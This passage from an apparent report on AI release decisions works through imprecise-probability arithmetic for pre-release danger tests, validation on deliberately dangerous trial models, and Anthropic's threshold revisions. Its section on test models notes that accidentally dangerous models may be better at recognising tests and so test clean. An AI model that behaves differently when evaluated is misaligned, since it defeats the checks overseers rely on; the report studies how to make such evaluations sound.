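The views agree most about the range, and none recommends routinely drawing a new one in each round. Doing so can reverse a plan even when nobody doubts the test. A surprise may still justify a new range. Anthropic's policy requires a fresh assessment of overall risk in each report. Anthropic also revised the definition of its automated research threshold in April and July 2026. The July revision clarified that a constant rate of progress would not cross the threshold, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

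Such revisions may be improvements, but they make it hard to tell whether a new conclusion comes from new evidence. After a revision, a developer could publish two assessments, one that keeps the old definition and updates the previous assessment on the new evidence, and one that starts afresh. If the two led to different decisions, readers would know that the change of definition or method was responsible. This suggestion is also an inference, though it follows the logic of Yanç's comparison between inherited and rebuilt ranges.

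The views disagree most about when to fix the decision rule, and Anthropic's experience is an argument against fixing everything early. When it stopped using prespecified evaluations in 2024, it said that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed often. A developer that had committed to an outdated test would gain little from being consistent.

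Before a round of evaluation, a developer can commit to releasing a model only if the upper probability of danger is below a certain figure, and still replace a test that turns out to be poor. Without a tolerance limit set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the developer has learned something or merely changed its mind about how much risk to accept. If a surprising result shows that the payoffs were wrong, the developer can change the limit, but it should explain the change before using the new one.

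### Validating the test first

The views would disagree less about the two-result test if the developer first tried it on models known to be dangerous. Suppose these trials narrow the range for how often a dangerous model tests clean from 40 to 100 percent down to 40 to 70 percent, and the other figures, including the tolerance limit of 11.1 percent, stay the same.

| | Before validation | After validation |
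|---|---|---|
| Chance q that a dangerous model tests clean | 40–100% | 40–70% |
| Danger after a clean result | 5.3–12.2% | 5.3–8.9% |
| Danger after a flag | 0–25% | 14.3–25% |
| Choice after a clean result | Hold | Release |
| Choice after a flag | Hold | Hold |
| Worst case of releasing only after a clean result | −0.08 | 0.16 |

A clean result now lowers the probability of danger under every prior, and a flag raises it, so dilation disappears. Releasing only after a clean result is worth at least 0.16, compared with 0.10 for releasing regardless of the result. The plan that is best before the test is also the one the developer will carry out.

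Nearly every approach then recommends releasing after a clean result and holding after a flag. Someone with a single prior would do this whatever average value of q between 40 and 70 percent they used. Maximum likelihood updating gives 8.9 percent after a clean result and 25 percent after a flag, and the geometric rule gives 5.3 and 14.3 percent, so both lead to the same choices. The rectangular set lowers the guaranteed value of the plan slightly, to about 0.154, but doesn't change the plan. A committed developer and a consistent planner also follow this plan, since neither faces a reversal.

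The developer can also calculate what validation is worth. Validation raises the best guarantee from 0.10 to 0.16, so a developer that would otherwise release the model untested could spend up to 0.06 per model on it. One that would otherwise run the test and hold after either result could spend up to 0.16. These figures assume that the trials turn out well. If the trials showed that dangerous models nearly always pass, the developer would learn that it needs another test.

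If each prior in the set assumes one fixed value of q, strict prior-by-prior updating keeps every value that could have produced the record, however poorly it fits. The developer has to add a rule for rejecting values that fit the trials badly, such as dropping those above a 95 percent upper confidence limit. If 29 models test clean in 50 independent trials, that limit is just under 70 percent. Alternatively, each prior can spread its probability over many values of q, so that the trials shift it towards the values that fit better.

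With these payoffs, releasing only after a clean result is at least as good as always releasing if q is no higher than 77.5 percent, so the trials don't have to show that q is at most 70 percent. The pass rate of safe models needs checking too. If it might be only 70 percent instead of 80, the result could again be uninformative, because a dangerous model might also pass 70 percent of the time.

Anthropic's policy includes a related plan for the automated research threshold, which is to adversarially test the methods it uses to audit its models. Its changelog also records that an earlier three-month evaluation schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This supports spending more time on the quality of a test and less on repeating it. The specific advice to measure pass rates on known dangerous models before relying on a release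 test, and to use those rates to set the range, is an inference from the arithmetic.

### Test models that differ from the real danger

The main weakness of validation is that researchers have to build most of the dangerous models they test. A model trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that became dangerous by accident, particularly if the second is better at recognising tests.

The two-result test shows how much difference the developer can tolerate. Suppose that a share w of dangerous models are unlike the trial models and always test clean, while the rest test clean at most 70 percent of the time. The highest possible value of q is then

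0.7(1 − w) + w = 0.7 + 0.3w.

If w is at most 25 percent, q is at most 77.5 percent and the remedy works. If w is above 25 percent, the developer would again plan to release whatever the result, but then hold after a flag. Once w is above a third, a clean result might indicate higher risk, and dilation returns. Once w is above two-thirds, the upper probability after a clean result exceeds the tolerance limit, and the developer holds after both results, as it did before validation.

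The trials can't measure w, because they only include models that researchers managed to build or find. Using several kinds of dangerous model, made by different teams and with different amounts of knowledge about the test, would make a high w less plausible. The developer would also need to repeat the trials as models improve. Still, whether w could exceed a quarter is easier to debate than whether a clean result means anything, and two people who disagree about w can see which decision their disagreement affects.

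### A check before each round

Before running a test, a developer can list the possible results, calculate the range each would leave, and write down the choice it would then make. It can compare these choices with the one it would make without the test. This check draws on the reasoning behind Good's theorem, in which free evidence helps only by changing a choice. Applying it routinely to ranges is this report's inference.

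In the two-result test before validation, the check reveals the reversal before anyone runs the test. It also shows that the decision after the test will be the same whichever result comes back, so the developer should try to improve the test before running it. The check doesn't show whether the mistake is releasing without the test or being cautious after it.

After validation, the test is useful because its results lead to different choices. The table extends this to several rounds, assuming q is the same in each round and the results are otherwise independent.

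| Clean rounds so far | Danger now | Danger after another clean round | Danger after a flag | Could the next result change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.3–8.9% | 14.3–25% | Yes |
| 1 | 5.3–8.9% | 2.7–7.8% | 12.7–14.8% | Yes |
| 2 | 2.7–7.8% | 1.4–6.9% | 7.7–11.4% | Yes, narrowly |
| 3 | 1.4–6.9% | 0.7–6.1% | 4.0–10.0% | No |

After three clean rounds, the developer would release the model even if a fourth round produced a flag. A fourth round on its own therefore can't affect the release, though it might be worth running for research or to help another developer.

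The developer has to apply the check to all the rounds it could still run, not only the next one. Two flags in a row after three clean rounds would raise the upper probability to 15.8 percent, and the developer would hold the model. Two more rounds could therefore be worth running even though one would not. Whether they are depends on their cost and on how likely two flags are, and here the views on when to stop testing differ again.
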